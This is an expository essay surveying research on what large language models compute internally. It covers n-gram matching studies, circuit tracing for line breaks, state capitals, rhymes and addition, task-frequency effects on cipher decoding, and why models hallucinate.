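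The wording of a language model's training data can matter more than the objective. Detkov and Thomson used next-token prediction to further train existing models on family relationships and orders of succession among 512 renamed people. One version of the text read "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and the other read "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", which leaves out the person in between. After training on the first version, the models almost never worked out relationships that the text implied but did not state. After the second, they got 73% of the unstated grandparents right, and 45% of the unstated predecessors and successors. Part of the success with grandparents may come from the wording, which nearly states the answer. Neither version enabled the models to reliably work out someone's child from sentences naming that child's parent.

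## What has been found inside large language models

Human writing comes with no record of its hidden states, unlike a simulated orbit or a game of Othello, so researchers need other ways to work out what a language model computes. Some count strings in a model's training text and check how often the counts alone give the same prediction as the model. Others trace the computation behind a single prediction. The counts match a large share of predictions, but tracing has found mechanisms that no table of short strings could contain.

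Counting and tracing studies have mostly used different models. The counting studies use models that were only pretrained, while the best-known tracing studies use Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, post-trained commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Differences between their results could come from model size or post-training as well as from the method.

### How many predictions short strings can match

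Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how often a Transformer's most probable next token matched a prediction from simple counting. He trained a model with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4, and defined rules that generalise the n-gram table. Each rule covers up to the last seven tokens, and for each token it either requires that exact token, skips it, or accepts any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed those three words in the training text, and another counts what followed "the", any single word and then "dog". There are 378 distinct rules.

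Nguyen then compared the model's top prediction with the rules' top predictions at about 22,000 tokens of new stories.

| Rules available, using up to seven tokens | How he picked the rule for each token | Same top prediction as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Longest string that occurs in the training text | Fixed in advance | 56.7% |
| Unbroken strings of any length | Closest to the model's output | 65.6% |
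| Strings with tokens skipped | Closest to the model's output | 71.1% |
| All 378 rules | Closest to the model's output | 78.0% |

With a slightly different measure of closeness, the best figure is 79%. For a model with 1.4 billion weights trained on Wikipedia, it is 68%.

Only the fixed rule predicts without using the model's output. For the other figures, Nguyen chose whichever rule came closest to that output. Unbroken strings draw on the same counts as the fixed rule, so the rise from 56.7% to 65.6% comes entirely from choosing the string's length after seeing the model's output. Nguyen calls his rules a description of the model rather than an explanation, because they give no way to tell in advance which rule will fit. If a language model did work by applying n-gram rules, it would still have to select one of the 378 at every token, and that selection could be complicated.

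Yetman gives the example of a squirrel reaching a bird feeder. If the squirrel represents its goal and the space around it, that one fact explains how it reaches the feeder in many different conditions. An account in terms of nerves and muscles needs a different explanation for each set of conditions. A list that assigns a different n-gram rule to each token has the same weakness, because it fits each case separately without predicting any of them.

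A match between a rule's predictions and a model's is also weak evidence about the mechanism wherever all good predictors agree. After "once upon a", a table of counts and a reader who follows the story both predict "time". Nguyen trained five copies of the model that differed only in the order of the training data. Wherever the copies made similar predictions, one of the rules usually fitted well, even after strings that were rare in the training text. The copies may all have learned the rule, or the next word may have been easy to predict by any method.

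The fixed rule alone agrees with the model more than half the time, so the last seven tokens are enough for most top predictions on simple text. This limits claims about depth. But Nguyen thinks it is obvious that leading models go well beyond such rules, for example when asked for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

### What models learn first

Early in training, the predictions of Nguyen's model moved closer to rules that use only a few tokens. Later they moved away from rules that use four tokens or fewer, but kept moving closer to those that use six or seven.

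Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested the order more directly. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, for which the research group EleutherAI published copies saved throughout training. They generated two kinds of nonsense text by drawing tokens at random, one according to how common each token is in Pythia's training data and the other according to which tokens usually follow the previous one. A model that relies only on the frequencies used to generate a text predicts that text as well as possible, whereas a model whose predictions assume coherent sentences does worse.

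The loss on both kinds of nonsense fell steeply, reached a low point between 64 and 256 training steps, and then rose until about step 1,000. It reached its low point earlier for single tokens than for pairs. The models therefore come close to what the sceptic describes early in training, then move away from it even though the objective stays the same.

After step 1,000 the loss on nonsense fell again, apparently for a different reason. Late in training, the largest Pythia model had a lower loss near the end of each nonsense text than near the beginning. This suggests that the model was learning the statistics of each text as it processed it, instead of relying on frequencies stored in its weights. Belrose and colleagues call this evidence correlational. In smaller models, the loss on nonsense rose again towards the end of training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that more sophisticated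 features had displaced the early statistics, and that larger models have the capacity for both.

*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, cites mechanistic work by Chang and Bergen (2025), who found that language models form a part early in training that predicts from the last token alone. *Position* also questions the usual interpretation, that networks prefer simple patterns. Networks may just learn whatever occurs most often, and common patterns may happen to be ones that simple statistics describe. If so, networks could learn a complicated regularity that affects many documents, plausibly line breaks, before a simple one that is rare.

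### How researchers trace a circuit

A circuit is a chain of internal steps that leads from the input to a prediction. Circuits are hard to find by looking at single neurons, because most neurons respond to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore used another method to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

1. They trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million features of the kind that a sparse autoencoder finds. Many have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "rhymes with 'it'".
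2. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final prediction. The result is a graph of influences.
3. They removed the weak influences, grouped related features by hand and labelled the groups.
4. They suppressed or strengthened those groups in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

The graph describes an imitation of Claude, so it only gives hypotheses about Claude itself. The researchers tested those hypotheses by intervening on the real model, and they had settled on the labels before they saw the results.

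### Where to break a line

The most detailed circuit found so far predicts line breaks, which is ordinary next-token prediction because a line break is itself a token. Code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width. If the width is 40 characters, the opening of Lincoln's Gettysburg Address breaks after "Four score and seven years ago our", because that line has 34 characters and adding a space and "fathers" would make 42. To predict the break, a model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line without being given the length of each token, predict the next word and check whether it fits. A table of short strings cannot do this, because the same few words can come before a line break in one document and before another word in the next.

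In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every width and usually predicted the line breaks correctly by the third line. To find out how, the researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. These averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them.

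A curve in six dimensions keeps neighbouring character counts far enough apart to distinguish, without the very large values that a straight line would need or the 150 dimensions it would take to give each count its own. The curve also makes it easy to compare the current count with the line width. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a small offset, and these heads respond strongly when the line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together give the number of characters left, and later layers combine this with the length of the likely next word.

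In one example, a line in a document 50 characters wide already had 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more with its space and full stop, and Claude predicted a line break. Gurnee and colleagues could change whether Claude broke the line by replacing the activations for 42 with those typical of other counts, in only the six dimensions that represent the count. When they removed those dimensions in an early layer, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. The model therefore uses the count to predict line breaks.

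The model approximates the character count. Heads in the first layer multiply the number of tokens since the last break by about four, the average length of a token, and adjust the estimate if the tokens are longer or shorter than usual. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate, though a probe on the result is still typically off by about five characters. Together the heads estimate a quantity that appears nowhere in the input, and the model compares it with another such quantity, although someone who holds the looser version of the sceptical view could call each head a heuristic.

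Surface cues can also disrupt the mechanism. In listings of code changes, the string "@@" marks a place where the count of a line's length may need to restart. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, some of the counting heads attended to it and the predicted line break became much less likely. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly strings common in code.

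In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the line-break circuit as his main evidence that next-token prediction does not describe what happens inside a model. He is right about this task, but it is less clear how far the finding extends to other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the line-wrapping test on models with public weights and reports that size alone does not determine how well they predict line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work that identified line breaking as a distinct skill in a Pythia model with 70 million weights and no post-training. Pretraining can evidently teach the skill, although the small model may use a different mechanism.

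### Two steps to a state capital

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found a path in the model from features for Dallas to features for Texas to features that promote the word "Austin". This path corresponds to working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. The model could instead have stored a direct link between the two cities.

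When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it gave words that were not capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a stored link from Dallas to Austin would still have produced "Austin". The model therefore used the state, which the prompt never names, as an intermediate step. Replacements that were not American states had to be applied more strongly to change the answer, perhaps because they fit the circuit less well.

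The graph shows positive connections from the Dallas features directly to "Austin", as well as the path through Texas. Tracing this one prompt therefore revealed both the shortcut that sceptics would expect and the reasoning that their critics would expect.

Other features depend less on particular strings. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the three prompts shared most of the important features in the middle of the network. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. The shared features still connected more strongly to English words. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that responded to many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and to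 pictures of it. When researchers fixed its activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. Such features group texts that share almost no tokens, which n-gram counts cannot do.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues found that a language model writing a rhyming poem can represent possible rhymes before it starts a line. They gave it a line ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme when it reached the end.

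Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model end the next line with "habit" instead. The model's choice of "like" earlier in that line also depended partly on these features. Suppressing them at any other token had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time.

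The 70% measures how readily the model writes towards a word that researchers planted, not how often it plans without help. Without that help, the researchers saw features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The true share could be higher, because their 30 million features may miss some planned words.

Results from later work on other models are more mixed. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a linear probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal was clearer in larger models. But when they swapped activations between prompts, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. In the other models, as in the one-layer Othello network, a probe could read information that had no visible influence on the output.

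*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard for planning: the same internal representation has to cause both the planned word and an earlier word that prepares for it. Some models meet this standard in easy cases. They have features for "accountant" that make them write "an" instead of "a", and removing those features changes the output. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. Steering made models plan more, especially larger ones. *What's the plan?* likewise reports that steering can change the rhyme or the answer to a question in many models. Together, the experiments suggest that many models can use a target word once they have one, but that fewer choose one early without steering.

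Rhyming also requires information about sound, and English spelling is an unreliable guide to sound. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* examined Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small post-trained model from Meta, and found an internal representation of the sounds of words, along with an attention head that promotes this information when the task is to rhyme. The model's arrangement of vowels resembles phoneticians' standard chart, with some notable differences. The model receives no audio, but information about pronunciation helps to predict what people write in verse.

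### Adding two numbers

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer at about 92. The other looks up the last digit, 5, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The model does not add two-digit numbers from a stored list of sums or by adding columns and carrying.

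Combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. This method needs no carrying, because the estimate already includes the carried ten. Two-digit numbers require only modest precision, but to add 3,647 and 5,986 the model would need an estimate less than 5 away from 9,633. Rules for the size and the last digit determine the whole answer for short sums, but they were not enough for multiplying three-digit numbers, where they left the middle digits unknown.

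Similar last-digit features are active outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for 6 and 9 helped the model predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A model that had only memorised the citation would not have changed its answer in this way. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute at which a measurement ended.

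When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, but the graph shows no such step. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, since it learned the explanations by imitating those in its training text.

Language models may also add geometrically. Gurnee and colleagues cite research in which models arrange numbers along a helix, a shape that allows addition by matrix multiplication. On a circle with ten positions, one for each last digit, adding 9 is nine tenths of a full turn, which moves 6 to 5. A rotation could therefore give the same result as the last-digit look-up. Whether a researcher finds a set of heuristics or one geometric operation may depend partly on how finely the method divides the network. In Gurnee and colleagues' study of line breaks, for example, ten separate features described the character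 count well, but the single curve they lay on gave a shorter explanation of the same activations.

### What "simple" means for each mechanism

These mechanisms differ in how many steps they take, how much the network has to store and which cues they use.

| Mechanism | Steps | What the network has to store | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram rule | One look-up | Counts for a vast number of strings | The exact last few tokens |
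| Direct link from Dallas to Austin | One | A link for every city and every question | The name of the city |
| From Dallas to Texas to Austin | Two | A state for every city, and an answer for every state and question | A state that the prompt does not name |
| Adding 36 and 59 | Several, partly in parallel | Sums of last digits and rough ranges | Last digits and approximate sizes |
| Breaking a line | Many, across several layers | Ways of estimating and comparing lengths | Lengths that the tokens do not state |

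Like the look-up table for multiplication, the one-step mechanisms are the simplest to run but can take the most storage. Suppose the training text mentions 1,000 cities, and the model only has to predict the capital of each city's state. Direct links from city to capital then take 1,000 entries, while going through the state takes 1,050, one for each city and one for each of the 50 states. If the model also has to predict the governor and three other facts about each state, direct links take 5,000 entries and the path through the state takes 1,250. A network with limited storage therefore gains from the extra step only when enough different predictions depend on the same intermediate fact.

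A mechanism that relies on surface cues is not necessarily unreliable. The addition circuit uses only the digits and sizes of the numbers, which are surface cues but determine the answer. Other surface cues, such as the "@@" string, mislead.

### Why one model can contain both

Each layer of a Transformer adds its results to a shared set of activations, which later layers can read directly. Different mechanisms can therefore contribute to the same prediction without one replacing another. Their contributions to each token's score add up, and the network then converts the scores into probabilities.

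For example, suppose "Austin" and one rival word start with equal scores, and each additional point multiplies the odds of "Austin" by about 2.7. A direct link worth 2 points gives "Austin" a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.18 bits. A path through Texas worth 3 points gives 0.95 and a loss of 0.07 bits. Both together give 0.993 and a loss of 0.01 bits. The direct link still lowers the loss after the network has learned the path through Texas, so the objective doesn't favor removing it unless using that capacity for something else would lower the loss more.

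Language models learn token frequencies and common pairs first because these help almost everywhere, and later mechanisms form in a network that already has them. Lindsey and colleagues found several paths at work in almost every prompt they traced. When the model names Michael Jordan's sport, one path leads from features for Jordan to "basketball", and another makes the names of sports more likely because the prompt contains the word "sport". Beckmann and Queloz would ask which mechanisms do a particular task in a particular model. They conclude that it is a mistake to ask where language models as a class belong on a scale from memorisation to understanding.

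### How much of a model tracing can explain

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases only from that quarter, and describe them as existence proofs and a biased sample. Even in these cases, the graphs cover only a small part of what the model does. The imitation network does not reproduce the model exactly, so the method adds error terms that nobody can interpret to make up the difference. The method also copies from the original model where each attention head attends, without explaining why. In the French version of the question about opposites, one crucial interaction seems to work by changing where heads attend, which the graph cannot show.

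Interventions also have limits. To turn opposites into synonyms, the researchers had to set the new features to six times their normal strength, which the model would not reach by itself. They also hold altered activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some of the internal effects they confirm follow automatically from the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento" in place of "Austin".

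The line-break study covers one task in far more depth, but Gurnee and colleagues still do not know how Claude combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles next words that take several tokens. They first tried to find the mechanism with probes alone and made little progress, because they had trained the probes on quantities that the model does not cleanly represent. They then used the tracing method to identify the right quantities.

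Post-training complicates the evidence from Claude. Lindsey and colleagues found features for harmful requests that were active mainly in conversations with a user. These drew on features for particular kinds of harmful content, which were active mainly in ordinary text. Post-training had apparently built the request features from material learned in pretraining. Line breaks, state capitals and rhymes all occur in pretraining text, so pretraining alone could have produced the circuits that handle them, but showing this would require the same tracing on the model before post-training.

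There is no good estimate of how much of a model's ordinary output each kind of mechanism produces. Nguyen's 78% covers every token in a sample of stories but compares only outputs. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside the model, but at prompts they chose because they found them interesting. A better estimate would require tracing circuits for a random sample of tokens from ordinary text, including the many that a short string already predicts. On those tokens, the model may be using the short string, a longer circuit that gives the same answer, or both.

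## Where the prediction objective shows in a model's behaviour

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work and explains one prompt at a time. Testing what a model gets right and wrong is much quicker, and it suits a more moderate form of the inference, in which the training objective helps predict the model's mistakes but does not settle how the model works. Experiments have confirmed several such predictions.

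### Predicting errors from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) took their method from biology and cognitive science, where researchers often explain an animal's strengths and weaknesses by the problem it evolved to solve. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year, remembers places better than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on buried food. Some biologists attribute human back pain to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. A language model's problem is to predict the next word of internet text (autoregression), using whatever computation a neural network allows.

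McCoy and colleagues derived predictions about tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability ought to be irrelevant. They expected models to do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text and when the task is common on the internet. They also expected the probability of the input to have a weaker effect.

Their argument about answers uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

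$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

If a model has learned the task perfectly, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer and the second makes no difference. If it is slightly unsure, the second factor can determine the answer. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" and wrote "own" instead of "owl". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first factor, the model's probability for the coded letters given the word, is 0.9 for "owl" and 0.001 for "own". The second factor, the probability of the word after "a bridge of their", is 0.00001 for "owl" and 0.9 for "own". Multiplying the two gives 0.000009 for "owl" and 0.0009 for "own", so the model would favour the wrong word by 100 to 1.

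McCoy and colleagues describe the problem a model has to solve, and do not claim that models compute these two factors. Many mechanisms that solve the problem imperfectly would make the same kind of mistake.

### Probable answers and common tasks

The experiments tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Several involved shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common in online forums, where people use it to hide spoilers.

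To vary the probability of the answer, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped some words for unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words. Decoding "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" takes the same steps as decoding a normal sentence. They also compared pairs of equally complex tasks, one more common than the other. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

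| Task | Easier version | Accuracy | Harder version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Normal sentences | 51% | Shuffled, unlikely words | 13% |
| Put a reversed sentence back in order | Normal sentences | 97% | Shuffled, unlikely words | 53% |
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form a word from a list of words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
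| Multiply and add | Celsius to Fahrenheit, ×9/5 + 32 | 33% | ×7/5 + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

The last two rows serve as a control. In a large public collection of web text, McCoy and colleagues found about 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order, but similar numbers for ascending and descending order. GPT-4's accuracy differed only between the two alphabetical orders, so reversing an order is not difficult for the model in general. The tokenizer is also unlikely to explain the errors in the tasks with letters, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that it receives as single tokens.

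The effects of answer probability and task frequency have different implications for the mechanism. A network with a general decoding procedure and a little uncertainty about the letters would do worse on improbable sentences, as in the owl example. The gap between a shift of 3 and a shift of 2 is much harder to explain this way, because anyone who can count three places back in the alphabet can count two. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones on the web, and below 3% on all the others. When it didn't write out its steps, it probably relied on something specific to the common ciphers, such as stored pairs of letters or words.

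With a shift of 13, GPT-4 was also better at encoding probable sentences than improbable ones (21% against 11%), and McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had memorised the coded forms of particular words. On rare shifts, its answers sometimes had almost nothing to do with the input. For example, when asked to decode a sentence about a university professor with a shift of 10, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech. For this model and this task, the evidence favours the looser version of step 3, a collection of heuristics.

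The objective alone would not have predicted these results. If forum users hid their spoilers with a shift of 2, we would expect the opposite ranking from the same objective. One result contradicted the predictions: GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, which is by far the most common in the web collection. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published, may have a different mix of documents. They claim only that some tasks are harder for models, not that those tasks are impossible. Most of their prompts asked only for the answer, and they expected higher scores if the prompts asked for intermediate steps.

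### The same tests on a model trained to reason

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also had some post-training, which the study left out of its analysis because next-word prediction takes up far more of the training. Leaving it out was less reasonable for o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in a long hidden text before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on the preview version of o1.

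o1's accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. With a shift of 13, it decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable, which were shuffled words. It did almost as well on the shuffled words as GPT-4 had done on normal sentences, but its accuracy dropped as steeply as GPT-4's between the most and least probable sentences.

For o1, the effect of task frequency nearly disappeared. It formed words from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, while GPT-4 had scored only 3% on second letters. A difference in difficulty can go undetected when scores are this high, so McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When all the words to sort began with "i", o1 was again better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also did better on ciphers with a shift of 13 than on those with a shift of 12 when the answers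 were improbable. Even when accuracy was equal, o1 could use far more hidden tokens for the rare version of a task, as it did with second letters.

o1 got 99.9% of the second-letter cases right, which a system that could form words only from first letters would not do, however many tokens it used. The extra tokens therefore suggest that o1 had a procedure for the rare task, but one that took more work. McCoy and colleagues propose two reasons why probability still matters. The model may favour probable words when it generates its hidden reasoning, as it does when it generates other text, and if it compares several lines of reasoning, it may select the one with the more plausible answer.

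### Familiar answers to changed questions

*Decoding Stumpers* (2023) quotes an old riddle in which a father dies in a traffic accident and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon cries out that the boy is their son. The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. People have shared altered versions online that state outright that the surgeon is the boy's father, and some chatbots have still answered that the surgeon is his mother. The familiar answer influenced these chatbots more than the riddle's actual wording did, much as "own" outweighed "owl".

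People tend to post the failures, so shared examples are only anecdotes. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested the effect systematically, pairing each of 97 well-known logic puzzles with a similarly worded version that has an obvious answer. Every model did much better on the original puzzles, although they are harder. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) uses similar pairs to test both models and people. In one original, a horse on a 5-metre rope reaches food 15 metres away, because nothing holds the other end of the rope. In the altered riddle, the rope is tied to a post and the food is 3 metres away, so the horse can reach it anyway.

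A model might get the easy version wrong because it cannot reason about the situation or because the familiar wording misled it. To tell these apart, the 2025 study also includes questions that keep the logic of the easy version but move it to a new setting. A model that fails the easy version but passes the one in a new setting can do the reasoning but fails to when the wording resembles something it has memorised.

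In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of failure in more recent models. In one of their examples, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home.

For their main test, Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 descriptions, each of which fit two similar scientists except for one added fact that ruled out one of them. The models saw only the two names and the description. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 used little reasoning, 61% of its errors were on questions for which it got both of the separate facts right. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists,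 six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors.

More reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%. The error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini did slightly worse with more reasoning. Gemini also helped write the questions, so its low error rate can't be fairly compared with the others'.

On another 500 questions about everyday choices like the car wash, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. These rates are harder to interpret because some of the answers are debatable. For example, one of the questions is whether to tell a projection operator about a spare cable in person or over the theatre's chat during a live show.

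Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to associations that are frequent in the pretraining text. They support this with a theorem, but it assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidates, which is close to the conclusion. They also acknowledge that they did not measure frequencies in the training text, whereas McCoy and colleagues counted several in public web collections.

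One of Hu and colleagues' checks goes against the simplest version of the explanation. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, yet every model made fewer errors on those. Hu and colleagues suggest that the misleading associations are between a person and a particular prize, institution or field. This is plausible, but models may also have learned more about famous people, which would make them easier to rule out.

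### False statements from a well-fitted model

Models also give wrong answers when no familiar answer competes with the right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Such plausible false statements are called hallucinations.

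Pretraining rewards a model for guessing facts it has not learned. Suppose a model has learned that a date follows a person's name and the words "was born on", but its training text never gives one particular person's birthday. Nothing about the name indicates the date, so the best prediction gives each day a probability of about 1/365, for a loss of 8.5 bits. Reserving some probability for "I don't know" would raise the loss, because writers who begin such a sentence go on to give a date. If the model samples from these probabilities, it states a wrong date 364 times in 365.

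Kalai and colleagues generalise this by comparing the tasks of generating true statements and judging whether a given statement is true. They use the language model as a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and prove that the model generates false statements at a rate at least about twice the judge's error rate. For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, they also estimate the hallucination rate from the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the text, we should expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The estimate uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of facts seen only once indicates how many are missing from the text.

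The result holds for models that are calibrated in a weak sense, meaning roughly that the statements to which they assign high probability appear in their output about as often as in real text. Training on the prediction loss tends to produce this calibration, because if a model gave too much total probability to these statements, scaling their probabilities down would lower the loss.

This argument does not depend on how the network computes its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues stress that it applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, not only to those trained on next-word prediction. Even a network with an excellent model of the world would invent birthdays for people it had never read about. Invented birthdays are therefore good evidence of how developers trained the model, but not evidence that it relies on shallow statistics.

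Other errors are evidence about the mechanism. An n-gram model that uses only the last two words completes "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way, so across the two prompts it gets "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that appear repeatedly, such as well-known books, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. When a model gets these wrong, the cause must be its design, its size or how it learned.

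Chatbots have also had post-training, which could teach them to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to do so because most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses then scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure. The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and penalising wrong answers accordingly. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing would raise a model's expected score only if it was more than 90% sure. If they are right, chatbots' hallucinations result partly from how developers grade models, so we can't attribute them all to next-token prediction.

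### The comparison with human biases

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski and colleagues reply to arguments from such failures by pointing out that people also fail systematically. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone. After reading "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", many people confidently remember having read "sleep". Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah who built it. Psychologists do not conclude from these errors that people cannot reason about probability or remember a list.

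People make errors much like the owl error. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi in which people read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. Correcting an improbable sentence is usually sensible, since most such sentences contain a slip. Doing so need not indicate a shallow mechanism in either people or models.

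This reply shows that a model can make a biased error and still have the ability in question, but not that the model does have it. We have separate evidence that people have the general ability, because someone who commits the conjunction fallacy can often get a similar question right when it is worded differently. We need the same kind of evidence for models, task by task. Hu and colleagues found some in the case of the scientists, where the models knew the facts and compared them well when the profiles were in the prompt. McCoy and colleagues' results for o1 provide it for second letters. GPT-4's 2% accuracy on a shift of 2 seems more likely to reflect a missing ability than a biased one, at least when it has to answer directly.

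The comparison also assumes that people would show similar effects on the same tasks, but McCoy and colleagues did not test people. They suspect that people would show most of the effects more weakly, and in particular that someone who had learned to decode one shift cipher would also be able to decode the others. If so, the comparison with people would explain the effect of answer probability better than the effect of task frequency.

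Someone defending a model could blame any failure on distraction or a misleading cue, so that explanation is informative only if it predicts which change will remove the error. If familiar wording caused the failure, moving the puzzle to a new setting should help, whereas a model that lacks the ability should fail there too.

### What the results of 2026 can show

Many of these errors come from models that are now one or more generations old, and the strongest current results are much better. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

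Counting short strings cannot produce such a score, because the problems are new to the model, their answers are hard to guess, and a solution takes many steps that depend on one another. The model may still make odd mistakes elsewhere, but the result shows that not everything it does is shallow statistics. It also shows that producing one token at a time does not prevent a system from solving hard problems.

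Astra's score is much weaker evidence about what next-token prediction teaches, because developers add so much to a pretrained model before they release it. Lin recommends that any description of a model's abilities state which tools the model had, how the surrounding software used the model, and how that software chose tokens from the model's probabilities. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could have taught Astra to plan a proof, look for errors and start again. Someone who restricts step 3 to pretrained models could accept the score and attribute all the depth to the later training.

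One difficulty with that position is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to a right answer, so the model has to produce some right answers before it can improve. Pretraining must have supplied enough ability for this to begin, but the final score does not show how much. Pretraining might have supplied a nearly complete ability to reason that only needed strengthening, or a stock of facts and partial methods that later training combined.

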